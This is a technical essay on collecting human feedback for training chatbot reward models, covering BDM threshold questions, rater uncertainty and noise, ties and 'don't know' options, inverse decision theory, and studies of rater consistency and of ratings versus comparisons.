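Under BDM, a rater who knows what an output is worth does best by answering truthfully. But raters are often unsure, and they may click the same button for different reasons. One doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, so they can't judge an answer about it. Another has read two birthday poems carefully but has no settled view on whether such a poem should be funny or tender. A third has stopped reading and is clicking at random. A pharmacist could settle the first rater's doubt but not the second's, and the third rater needs supervision.

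### A safe answer and a gamble

One kind of doubt is about facts. For example, answer A is worth 0.6 for certain on a scale from 0 to 1, while answer B contains a useful claim that the rater can't check. B is worth 0.8 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The rater thinks the claim has a 60% chance of being true, so B is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on average.

Suppose the developer asks threshold questions with real stakes, so the rater receives the output after answering yes and the threshold value t after answering no. B is worth 0.48 on average, so a rater who cares only about the average says yes to B when t is at most 0.48. If thresholds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this rater says yes to A 60% of the time and to B 48% of the time, so the reward model ranks A first.

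That result depends on the rater's attitude to risk. If their utility is the square root of the value, B is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 0.29, because (0.6 × √0.8)² = 0.288. If their utility is the square of the value, B is worth a guaranteed 0.62, which puts it ahead of A. Paying the rater in chances of winning a prize removes this dependence. They then say yes to B 48% of the time whatever their attitude to risk, provided they treat a 60% chance of an 80% chance as a 48% chance.

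Stakes matter here as much as the form of the question. A rater on a flat fee who is asked whether B is worth at least 0.7 may think "probably" and say yes. They will do the same for every t up to 0.8, and B will end up with a value of 0.8. But if they imagine one possible outcome each time and answer for that, they will say yes 60% of the time for thresholds up to 0.8 and never above, which averages 0.48 again. This works for any belief about v between 0 and 1, because

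∫ P(v ≥ t) dt from 0 to 1 = the expected value of v

In a pairwise comparison, an unsure rater's choice can depend on how the question is worded. B is better than A with probability 0.6, so a rater asked "Which answer is probably better?" should choose B. If the question is "Which would you rather receive?", a risk-neutral rater who will really get the chosen answer should choose A, because its expected value is higher. If the form says only "Which is better?", the rater has to decide which of these two questions to answer. Paying raters for agreeing with experts encourages them to choose B, since experts who know the truth will prefer B 60% of the time.

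Comparisons and averages can disagree in this way even if no rater is unsure. Suppose B's claim is true for 60% of users, and every rater knows which group they belong to. Then 60% choose B, although its average value is still 0.48. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call a fact like group membership "hidden context" when it is missing from the reward model's data (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023). They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks outputs by their average chance of being preferred to the others, whereas least-squares training on ratings recovers the average value.

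### Which number does a rating report?

A numerical rating of B could be 0.48, the mean of the rater's beliefs, or 0.8, which is both the median and the most likely value. The best one to report depends on how the developer penalizes mistakes.

| Penalty when the true value comes out | Average penalty for reporting 0.48 | Average penalty for reporting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.154 | 0.256 |
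| Absolute error | 0.384 | 0.320 |
| 1 if the report misses by more than 0.05, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Squared error favors the mean, and the other two penalties favor 0.8. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) gives the general rule that squared error rewards reporting the mean and absolute error rewards reporting the median. He illustrates the danger of ignoring this rule with three imaginary forecasters of a volatile asset price. One knows the process that generates the price and always reports the correct mean. The second always says 5, and the third always says 0.05. The informed forecaster has by far the lowest squared error, but the one who always says 0.05 has a slightly lower absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97. When errors are measured relative to the forecast, the one who always says 5 has the lowest error.

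The mode is also hard to elicit when the quantity is continuous. On a scale with a limited number of marks, paying only for an exact match rewards the most likely mark. For a continuous quantity, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, report that no penalty makes the mode the best report in general, and they proved that computing it from a few other elicited quantities doesn't work either. Paying for reports within a distance δ of the truth only approaches the mode as δ shrinks, according to *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019), and when δ is very small, almost nobody gets paid.

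Most raters are not told of any penalty for error. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who warned that when forecasters are asked for a "best prediction", some may report the mean and others the median or mode. He recommends announcing the penalty in advance or naming the quantity wanted. A developer could ask, "If you saw 100 answers like this one, what would their average value be?" The developer can also offer a prize with probability 1 − (report − true value)², which makes the mean the best report for cautious raters too.

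### What random mistakes do to each form

Careless raters add errors that have nothing to do with the output. Suppose a rater gives the wrong reply to a threshold question with probability e. They say yes either because v is at least t and they answer correctly, or because it isn't and they make a mistake. With evenly drawn thresholds,

share of yes = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e = e + (1 − 2e)v

If e is 0.1, values of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As long as e is below one half, the order and the relative sizes of the differences stay the same, because every difference shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e. A developer who knows e can then recover the original values exactly.

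Error rates that vary between outputs do more damage. An output worth 0.8 with an error rate of 0.3 gets a yes 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% of the time. An output worth only 0.7 that nobody misjudges gets a yes 70% of the time, so it scores higher. Raters probably make more mistakes on difficult medical answers than on birthday poems. If the error rate were 0.3 on medical prompts and zero on poems, the reward model would give a medical improvement only 40% of the weight it gives an equal improvement in a poem.

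Some people also tend to say yes. If a rater says yes without thinking with probability a and otherwise answers correctly, the share of yes answers is a + (1 − a)v. This raises every value below 1 but keeps the order if a is constant. If a friendly tone makes people more likely to agree, the order can change. A friendly answer worth 0.5, with a = 0.3, gets 65% and beats a plain one worth 0.6 with a = 0. Asking half the questions in reverse ("Is this worth less than t?") and counting a no to those as a yes changes the share to a/2 + (1 − a)v, which pulls values towards the middle instead of upwards. The order can still be wrong when a varies between answers. The friendly answer now gets 50%, which is correct, but a friendly answer worth 0.9 gets 78% and loses to a plain one worth 0.8.

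Mistakes in judging the value affect the answers differently from slips of the finger. Suppose the rater judges the value 0.2 too high half the time and 0.2 too low the other half. In the middle of the scale the errors cancel, so an output worth 0.5 still gets a yes half the time. Near the ends they don't, because no threshold lies above 1 or below 0. An output worth 0.95 looks worth either 0.75 or 1.15, so it gets a yes on either 75% or 100% of thresholds, an average of 87.5%. An output worth 0.85 averages 82.5%, so the gap between the two is half what it should be. When the thresholds are sums of money, the developer can avoid this problem at the top of the scale by drawing them from a range that extends well above the value of the most valuable output.

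Numerical ratings have much the same problem. A rater whose estimate is above the top of the slider has to give the maximum, which compresses differences between good outputs. If a careless rater picks a random mark with probability g, the average rating is (1 − g)v + g/2. This matches the formula for threshold questions with e = g/2, because a rater who guesses at a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. A rater who gives 0.7 whenever they aren't paying attention pulls the average towards 0.7 instead.

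An advantage of comparisons is that random errors can't reverse the result for a single pair if the error rate is below one half. If a share p of attentive choices favor A, an error rate of e changes the share to e + (1 − 2e)p, which is still above one half whenever p is. This holds even when errors are more common for some pairs than for others. If the developer shuffles the positions, a habit of clicking the left-hand answer also becomes a random error.

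A careless rater's choices preserve the order of the responses' scores better than the sizes of the gaps between them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of such a rater. In one, the rater sometimes labels at random and is otherwise fully attentive. In the other, the rater's attention θ multiplies the gap, so they choose at random when θ = 0 and follow the Bradley–Terry model when θ = 1. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) writes the first model as α/2 + (1 − α) times the Bradley–Terry probability, where α is the chance of labeling at random, though it fits the formula to choices by AI models rather than by people.

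| Attentive share choosing A | True gap | Gap with 20% random choices | Gap with attention of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 2.30 |

Low attention halves every gap, so their ratios stay the same. Occasional random choices cut the largest gap by more than half but the smallest by only a fifth. A reward model that combines comparisons of different difficulty can therefore rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A beats B by a true gap of 1 and none of the raters' choices are reversed, while C beats B by a true gap of 2 but 30% of the choices are reversed. The second gap then looks like 0.63, and A appears to be better than C. Direct comparisons of A and C would reveal the mistake.

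Choices and ratings can also disagree because they have different amounts of noise, even when people's preferences are the same in both. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. Comparisons have little noise, so the first group chooses A 90% of the time and the second group 10%, and A wins 58% of comparisons. Separate ratings of the two answers are noisier. The first group rates A higher only 55% of the time and the second group 5%, so A wins only 35% of the time.

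*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce, and applies this to 323 earlier experiments and 424 more recent ones in which people faced a safer and a riskier lottery. In about 70–80% of the experiments, people picked the safer lottery more often than their stated valuations implied, a result that many psychologists had taken to mean that people have no stable preferences. Yet 80–90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences. Where the researchers could link each person's choices to their valuations, and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. Even in those data, neither choices nor valuations consistently made people look more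 cautious.

If carelessness varies between people, a developer can try to find the attentive ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker chatbot, and estimates each user's attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger one. It then trains only on the attentive users' labels. But a careful user who prefers the weaker chatbot's style would look careless.

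### A small difference or a doubtful one?

Doubt also varies between prompts, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that it doesn't. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise level q(x) for each prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x))

A reward gap of 1 with noise q = 1 and a gap of 3 with q = 3 both give a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-reward response, so correcting an obvious spelling mistake can again look as important as correcting dangerous advice. Multiplying a prompt's rewards and noise by the same positive number doesn't change the choice probabilities, so we can learn only the gap divided by the noise from choices.

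Khorasani and colleagues found when extra information about strength could separate them. Suppose each comparison comes with a known margin m, in units of reward, and the developer somehow knows the quantity s = (gap − m)/q for each. For three answers to one prompt, the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Adding the first two values of s and subtracting the third therefore cancels the gaps:

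s(A, B) + s(B, C) − s(A, C) = −(m(A, B) + m(B, C) − m(A, C)) / q

If all three margins are 1, the bracket equals 1 and the equation determines q. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the bracket is 0 and q could be anything. More generally, the theorem shows that the noise level can be recovered if and only if the margins can't be written as differences between numbers assigned to the individual answers.

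Real graded comparisons don't meet these conditions. Raters give labels such as "slightly better" instead of margins in units of reward, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair. The researchers therefore trained one network to predict noise from a prompt's features, and they caution that its output may reflect the chatbot's own errors as well as raters' doubt. A chatbot trained with this method and a correction for answer length beat one trained with ordinary DPO about two-thirds of the time on their HelpSteer3 test prompts, as judged by a reward model. The method could be useful for training even if it doesn't measure doubt correctly.

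### When doubt reveals what people care about

A rater's uncertainty can help a developer learn the rater's preferences, if the developer knows how large the uncertainty is. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of deciding whether to quarantine a traveler. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveler, so the developer learns nothing about anyone's values from the decision. If the traveler has symptoms and no test result, people who care more about public health will decide differently from people who care more about individual freedom.

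The researchers study this with inverse decision theory, which works out how much a person minds each kind of mistake from their yes-or-no decisions. Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient costs c, and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating costs (1 − q)c on average and not treating costs q(1 − c). The doctor should therefore treat when

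(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

The doctor's own threshold is c. If they treat patients with a 30% chance of a heart attack but not those with a 20% chance, c must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. To find c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p · ε) decisions

where p is roughly the density of cases close to the threshold. With cases spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can do better in every case by more than a constant factor. If every case is clear-cut, p is 0, and for some doctors any method will be wrong by at least ε half the time or more, however many decisions it sees.

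A developer could use this by telling raters the chance that the claim in answer B is true and asking whether the chatbot should give B. The developer varies that chance instead of t, and the threshold is the rater's own. A rater who approves B at 97% but not at 95% has a c of about 0.96, so they consider a wrong approval about 24 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

Estimates this close to 1 have to be very precise. If c is 0.94, give or take 0.05, a wrong approval could be anywhere from 8 to 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Reducing the margin to 0.005 takes about 740 decisions if the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only 74 if the developer spreads them between 0.9 and 1. The decisions also compare two mistakes about the same prompt, so they don't determine how much the medical answer matters relative to a poem.

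The method requires the developer to know the odds as the rater sees them. Otherwise, when a rater rejects B, the developer can't tell whether they strongly suspect the ibuprofen claim is false or strongly dislike small risks. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimise their expected loss, which they acknowledge real people may not do. They do allow for some systematic mistakes, such as a hurried doctor looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the researcher knows which information the doctor used, the method needs no more decisions than it would without the mistake. If the researcher has to work this out, the guarantee requires about four times as many decisions to halve the error, under further assumptions.

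In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) choose the cases to ask about instead of waiting for them to arise. They run a binary search for the expert's threshold, c, and if every answer is reliable, they can find it to within about 0.03 with four questions. They assume that the expert wants the computer to learn the right threshold, which removes the incentive to exaggerate that adaptive questions normally create.

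They also proved that any rater whose chance of saying yes rises with q behaves like someone who draws a new threshold for every question. A rater who gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time acts as if their threshold were 0 a quarter of the time, 1 another quarter and c the rest. The average of these thresholds is pulled towards the middle as before, to 0.25 + 0.5c, but the median is still c. Robertson and colleagues therefore ask about several similar cases until a statistical test establishes the majority answer before moving on. Progress slows near the threshold, where yes and no are almost equally likely.

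In a test with 569 breast cancer records, simulated experts looked at only some of the available measurements. The adaptive method's estimates of the threshold were off by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for learning from a fixed set of decisions. The method can estimate a typical threshold, but it can't explain why the answers varied, because noise, disagreement within a group and a shifting personal standard can all produce the same pattern of answers.

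### Raters without a settled preference

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers too readily assume there is a preference to measure. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other sources of answers. A "non-attitude" is an answer from somebody who has no opinion but has to click something. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as a joke in the first poem. A measurement artifact comes from the question, for instance when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting.

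Treating all of this uncertainty as random noise around a true value would hide its different causes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But if A usually appears first, the rater could reach the same 75% by favouring whichever answer comes first. Asking again later, rewording the question and changing the order can help distinguish these cases. Repeating the question won't reveal that a rater always reads "helpful" as "comforting", because their answers will be consistent.

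A rater with no opinion of a poem says yes about half the time at every threshold t. Training on the average would give the poem 0.5, just as if the rater really valued it at that. The test for raters who say yes to everything can separate these two cases, because it checks whether yes answers become rarer as t goes up. With repeated comparisons of the same two poems, it is harder to tell a rater who finds them equally good from one who has no idea, since both may choose each poem half the time. The threshold test can't tell a rater with no opinion from one who isn't reading.

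### Ties and "don't know"

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two old extensions of the Bradley–Terry model to handle ties. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that people can't detect a difference below some size α. If d is the gap between the scores,

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α), and the rest are ties

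Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good answers tie half the time. In training, a win moves the two answers' scores further apart, while a tie moves them closer together.

Without a tie button, raters have to pick a winner even when they see a tie. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved that this shrinks the estimated reward gaps between answers, but doesn't change their order, if raters follow Rao and Kupper's model and flip a coin whenever they see a tie. If equal answers tie half the time, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.38, a loss of a quarter, while a gap of 6 becomes 5.5. The loss never exceeds 0.51, but it is a larger share of small gaps.

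Collecting ties and then discarding them creates a different problem. The result depends on which model describes the raters, as the figures below show for a true gap of 2.

| What the developer does with ties | Estimated gap if Rao and Kupper are right | Estimated gap if Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each as half a win for both answers | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Drops them | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Ties are common enough that how they are counted matters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots on Arena, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Dropping the ties made chatbots look further apart than counting each tie as half a vote for each chatbot.

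Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, whereas their tie-aware versions could use them without this loss. However, they created the ties by selecting pairs with similar automatic scores, and Liu, Ge and Zhu used AI models to label theirs, so neither experiment shows what human raters mean when they choose a tie. Developers can also make ties on purpose. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) changes superficial features of a preferred answer while keeping its substance, then trains the chatbot to treat the two versions as equally good. Such a tie is informative because it teaches the chatbot which features shouldn't matter.

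"Don't know" should be a separate button from "tie". If a rater who can't check whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril has to choose a tie, training on it would pull the scores of the safe and dangerous answers together, even though the rater never judged them equally good. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a tie option and a separate "Both bad / cannot judge" option. This is better than a single button, but the second option still combines two different replies. "Both bad" is a judgement about quality that a comparison normally can't express, while "cannot judge" is a reason to ask someone else.

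Dropping every "don't know" would leave the reward model with few examples of difficult medical answers, so the developer should send those answers to a pharmacist if possible. Raters may also press "don't know" because it is the quickest way through a tedious task. One solution is to set rewards that make honesty worthwhile. For example, if choosing the answer that an expert panel prefers wins a prize, and "don't know" wins the same prize with probability 0.7, a rater does best to choose an answer only when they are at least 70% sure. The rater who is 60% sure that B is better would press "don't know".

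### Asking how sure the rater is

The developer could ask directly for the chance that B is better. This is more informative than a forced choice, but it measures confidence, and the developer may need the size of the difference too. In the example, B is better by 0.2 if its claim is true and worse by 0.6 if it is false. The expected difference is

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.12

so A is better on average. Training the Bradley–Terry model on a label of 0.6 for B gives a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in B's favor. The softer label prevents an infinite gap but still gets the order wrong. A rater who reports B's value in each case, along with the chance of each, supplies everything needed to compute the 0.48.

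Graded comparisons similarly mix up the size of a difference with the rater's confidence in it. "Slightly better" might mean that the rater is certain of a small difference or doubtful about a large one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements for testing models, because raters who repeated the task were less consistent about the "slightly better" ones. That makes the test more reliable but may also exclude large differences that were hard to judge.

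### Paying people to find out what they value

People sometimes need to make an effort to learn what something is worth to them. Someone offered a month of a new chatbot might need to use it for a week to find out. Under BDM, a person who hasn't made the effort still does best to report the value they expect. If people's mistakes were independent, the average over many people would still be right. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that the average can be wrong when many people make the same mistake.

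In their example, the product is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half. Finding out for certain costs more than 1, so nobody does it. Everybody gets a free clue, which we can imagine as a demonstration. It is equally likely to be a flattering one that impresses everyone or an accurate one that impresses only the people who would benefit. Nobody knows which kind they saw.

Half of all people would benefit, and they are always impressed. The other half are impressed only when the demonstration is flattering, which happens half the time. An impressed person therefore calculates their chance of benefiting as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, and reports that. Someone who isn't impressed reports 0. If the demonstration was flattering, everyone reports 2/3. If it was accurate, half report 2/3 and half report 0, for an average of 1/3. The true average is 1/2 in both cases, so the developer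 is always off by 1/6 even though every report is honest, and asking more people doesn't help. A developer who knew the general odds would have correctly guessed 1/2 without asking anyone.

Camara and colleagues add a stage before BDM in which each person predicts the average amount the others will report. People earn a bonus for accurate predictions, under a scoring rule that makes it best to state their real beliefs. They then take part in BDM as usual, and the developer averages the amounts they report there to get an estimate.

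Paying people for learning about others can also lead them to learn about themselves, as the developer wants, because a person's own value can be a clue to what the others will report. Someone who was impressed by the demonstration and then finds the product useless knows that the demonstration was flattering, and can predict that uninformed people will report 2/3. If the bonus is large, finding this out is worth the effort. As more people do so, the average moves towards 1/2 whichever demonstration they saw, and there is less left to predict. In general, the bonus encourages people to learn until their remaining mistakes are nearly uncorrelated and so cancel in a large group.

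The mechanism doesn't always reach this outcome. If nobody knows anything at first and everyone reports the same expected value, the predictions are already perfect and nobody gains by learning more. Camara and colleagues proved that in a large enough group there is always an equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing what they do) in which the estimate approaches the average that fully informed people would report. In every other equilibrium, the estimate is at least as good as the best guess made without asking anyone, whereas BDM alone can do worse than that guess.

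This guarantee covers the average value. The researchers proved that no mechanism can offer the same guarantee in every equilibrium for many other quantities, including the share of people who value a product above a fixed price. A threshold question with a single fixed t measures that share. If people's values are independent, uninformed people can all give the same report whether their eventual opinions will be widely spread or close together, and learning their own value doesn't help them predict anyone else's. Random thresholds fit the guarantee better because their average answer estimates the mean.

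The theorem also assumes an unlimited budget and a very large group. The people in it must agree at the outset on how likely everything is, and each must be able to learn their own value at some finite cost. Camara and colleagues leave tests with real participants to future work. If a week of use is enough for people to form an opinion, the developer might do better to give them that week before asking.

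## How consistently do people answer each kind of question?

Raters disagree with each other, change their minds between sessions, and give different answers depending on details of wording and layout. Threshold questions, numerical ratings and pairwise comparisons all work best when raters have a settled view of each output and report it.

### How reliable is one rater?

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) collected ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers from the same people. They used 100 exchanges from the PRISM dataset, each with two answers. Some raters read the answers, and others heard a computer voice speak them. For each exchange, a rater scored both answers on PRISM's 1–100 slider, then picked the better one or marked a tie. After the team excluded people who failed an attention check, 94 raters remained, about nine for each answer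 in each medium.

Their main measure for the sliders was the intraclass correlation coefficient. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) explains measures of this kind as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from noise or raters' biases. For a single rater, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging several raters helps. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, then

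reliability of the average of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.24, four raters reach 0.56 and nine reach 0.74.

Raters' choices mostly agreed with their slider ratings, as expected, since each rater had just set both sliders. When people reading text chose a winner, their two ratings were 42 points apart on average, and when they called a tie, 3 points apart. Listeners chose a winner at smaller gaps, with an average of 28 points and a median of 20. If a developer treated every gap below 25 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' clear choices would be counted as ties.

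The study doesn't show which kind of question produces more agreement between people. The reported agreement on raw choices is almost zero, but answers were labeled by the order in which they appeared, so two raters who preferred the same answer could count as disagreeing if they saw the answers in different orders.

Order also affected the ratings, with the second answer getting about 2.6 points more than the first. A developer who shuffles and records the order can correct choices for it by adding a constant for the second position to the Bradley–Terry model and estimating it along with the rewards. Broukhim and colleagues recommend ratings for audio partly because they think choices can't be corrected for order afterwards, which seems too pessimistic.

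Whether people read or heard the answers mattered more than the order. When preferences were averaged over about nine people in each group, readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Some of that disagreement is noise, since neither average was perfectly reliable.

People also give different answers when they make the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 75 graded comparisons in a second session and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time if they had first said "much better" and 59% if they had said "slightly better". If nobody switched to a tie, we'd expect 68% from people who pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement was a little higher for music in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), where annotators judged 500 pairs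 again and matched the original labels about 75% of the time.

### Do people agree more on yes or no?

Annotators agree more often when they have fewer options, even if they are no more reliable. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), annotators rated how much political texts relied on evidence and on intuition. On average, about half of a text's annotators gave its most common score. Converting the same ratings into two categories raised that share to 72%.

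With two categories, the most common answer always gets at least half the votes, and it would get 62% of them on average if ten people answered at random. On the original scale, the reliability of one annotator was only 0.14 for evidence and 0.16 for intuition, and merging categories can't add information that the ratings lacked.

*VoiceNet* (2026) comes closer to a real threshold question. Annotators listened to a voice clip and judged, yes or no, whether it showed an attribute, such as a particular talking style, at a stated level. On 5,583 clips with three answers each, two annotators agreed 49.4% of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance.

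This is a bad result for yes-or-no questions, though the study's design probably made it worse. An AI model had already selected clips that seemed to match the stated level, which removed many that annotators could easily have rejected. Annotators also had to judge whether a clip showed the attribute *at* that level, so a no could mean they heard either too much of it or too little. A threshold question avoids this ambiguity because annotators judge whether there is *at least* that much. Still, a yes-or-no format clearly doesn't help people who can't tell what the levels mean.

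### When ratings and comparisons conflict

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers conflict about 60% of the time. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. For each of 500 pairs, the team combined three workers' judgements in each format, converted the ratings into a comparison and checked whether it matched the direct one.

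| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both forms favored the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both forms gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One form gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The forms favored opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the conflicts therefore involve a tie rather than a reversal. Ties arise easily on a seven-point scale, especially if researchers round the average of several ratings to a whole number, as Bansal and colleagues did when measuring agreement between workers. Agreement between the two forms of feedback is still poor. Among pairs where both produced a winner, the winners differed a third of the time. Overall, the two forms matched on 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected from unrelated answers with the same shares of wins and ties.

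But different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. The team also measured how well a fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side said "equal". The score was 62.7%, and the ratings and comparisons score 63.1% when matched the same way. This isn't quite a fair benchmark, because one worker is noisier than a group of three, but it means that switching from ratings to comparisons may not have caused most of the conflict. Conflict was also common when the scale stayed the same. When workers rated both answers in a pair side by side, still from 1 to 7, the results conflicted with the separate ratings 58% of the time.

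A better test has the same people use both forms, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* with 15 art experts and 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each group of 50 paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and compared pairs. The team turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

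Each expert made 612 comparisons per quality but gave only 50 ratings, so the comparisons provided much more data. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. The coarse scale may explain some of that advantage, since a five-point rating can sort 50 paintings into only five groups. I expect a slider would narrow the gap, but the study didn't include one.

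The ratings were still useful for placing the comparison results on the 1–5 scale. When the experts agreed on a painting's rating, the team used that rating as a fixed point. With these fixed points, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Raters also have to decide what "better" means. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short paths. Suppose one path picks up a coin but leads away from the destination, and the other heads straight for it. Someone who knows all the point values can still prefer either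 path, because the first has earned more points so far but the second shows better decisions.

The researchers tried to move people towards one standard or the other, and compared their choices with those of a control group.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards points earned | Shift towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
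| Train people to use the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game, then test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

The control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions asked either which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. In a second version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, rewording had no significant effect in the intended direction. One new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved people towards a standard that the researchers had meant to encourage with a different question.

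With nine or ten people per group, small effects would be easy to miss. Chatbot answers also have no official point values, so a developer can't use the display in the first row. But raters face the same ambiguity when an answer gives the right advice about ibuprofen for a wrong reason. If asked only which answer is better, they must decide whether to judge the advice or the reasoning. Training raters seems to settle this more dependably than changing a few words, at least when they can apply the standard without much effort. The researchers suspect that the decision-quality standard didn't carry over to the second game because computing it tired people out.

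### What if there is no preference to measure?

Ghafouri and colleagues think inconsistency often starts before the rater reads the question. They place answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, through constructed preferences, to genuine preferences. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and repair faulty questions or screen the annotators. They would train on answers as given only when those answers reflect genuine preferences.

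In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Psychologists later found that some people chose A over B but gave B the higher number when rating each separately. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people are prone to the same inconsistency when answering value-laden questions about AI outputs, though they accept that people probably do have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

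A fourth proposed check, in addition to repeating, rewording and reordering questions, is to ask about related items and see whether the answers fit together. The score for the first three checks is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer. On a 100-point scale, answers up to 15 points apart can count as the same. For comparisons, a score near 0.5 suggests guessing. The first three checks can't catch a rater who says yes to everything or rates everything 90, because those answers get a perfect score.

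The researchers applied the checks to two existing datasets of numerical ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. The PRISM percentage is hard to reconcile with the reported average difference of 23.7 points over all its pairs, because it implies that four-fifths of them differ by less than 15.

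In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had rated an identical answer from the same chatbot to an identical prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected cases with large differences between ratings, so this doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content.

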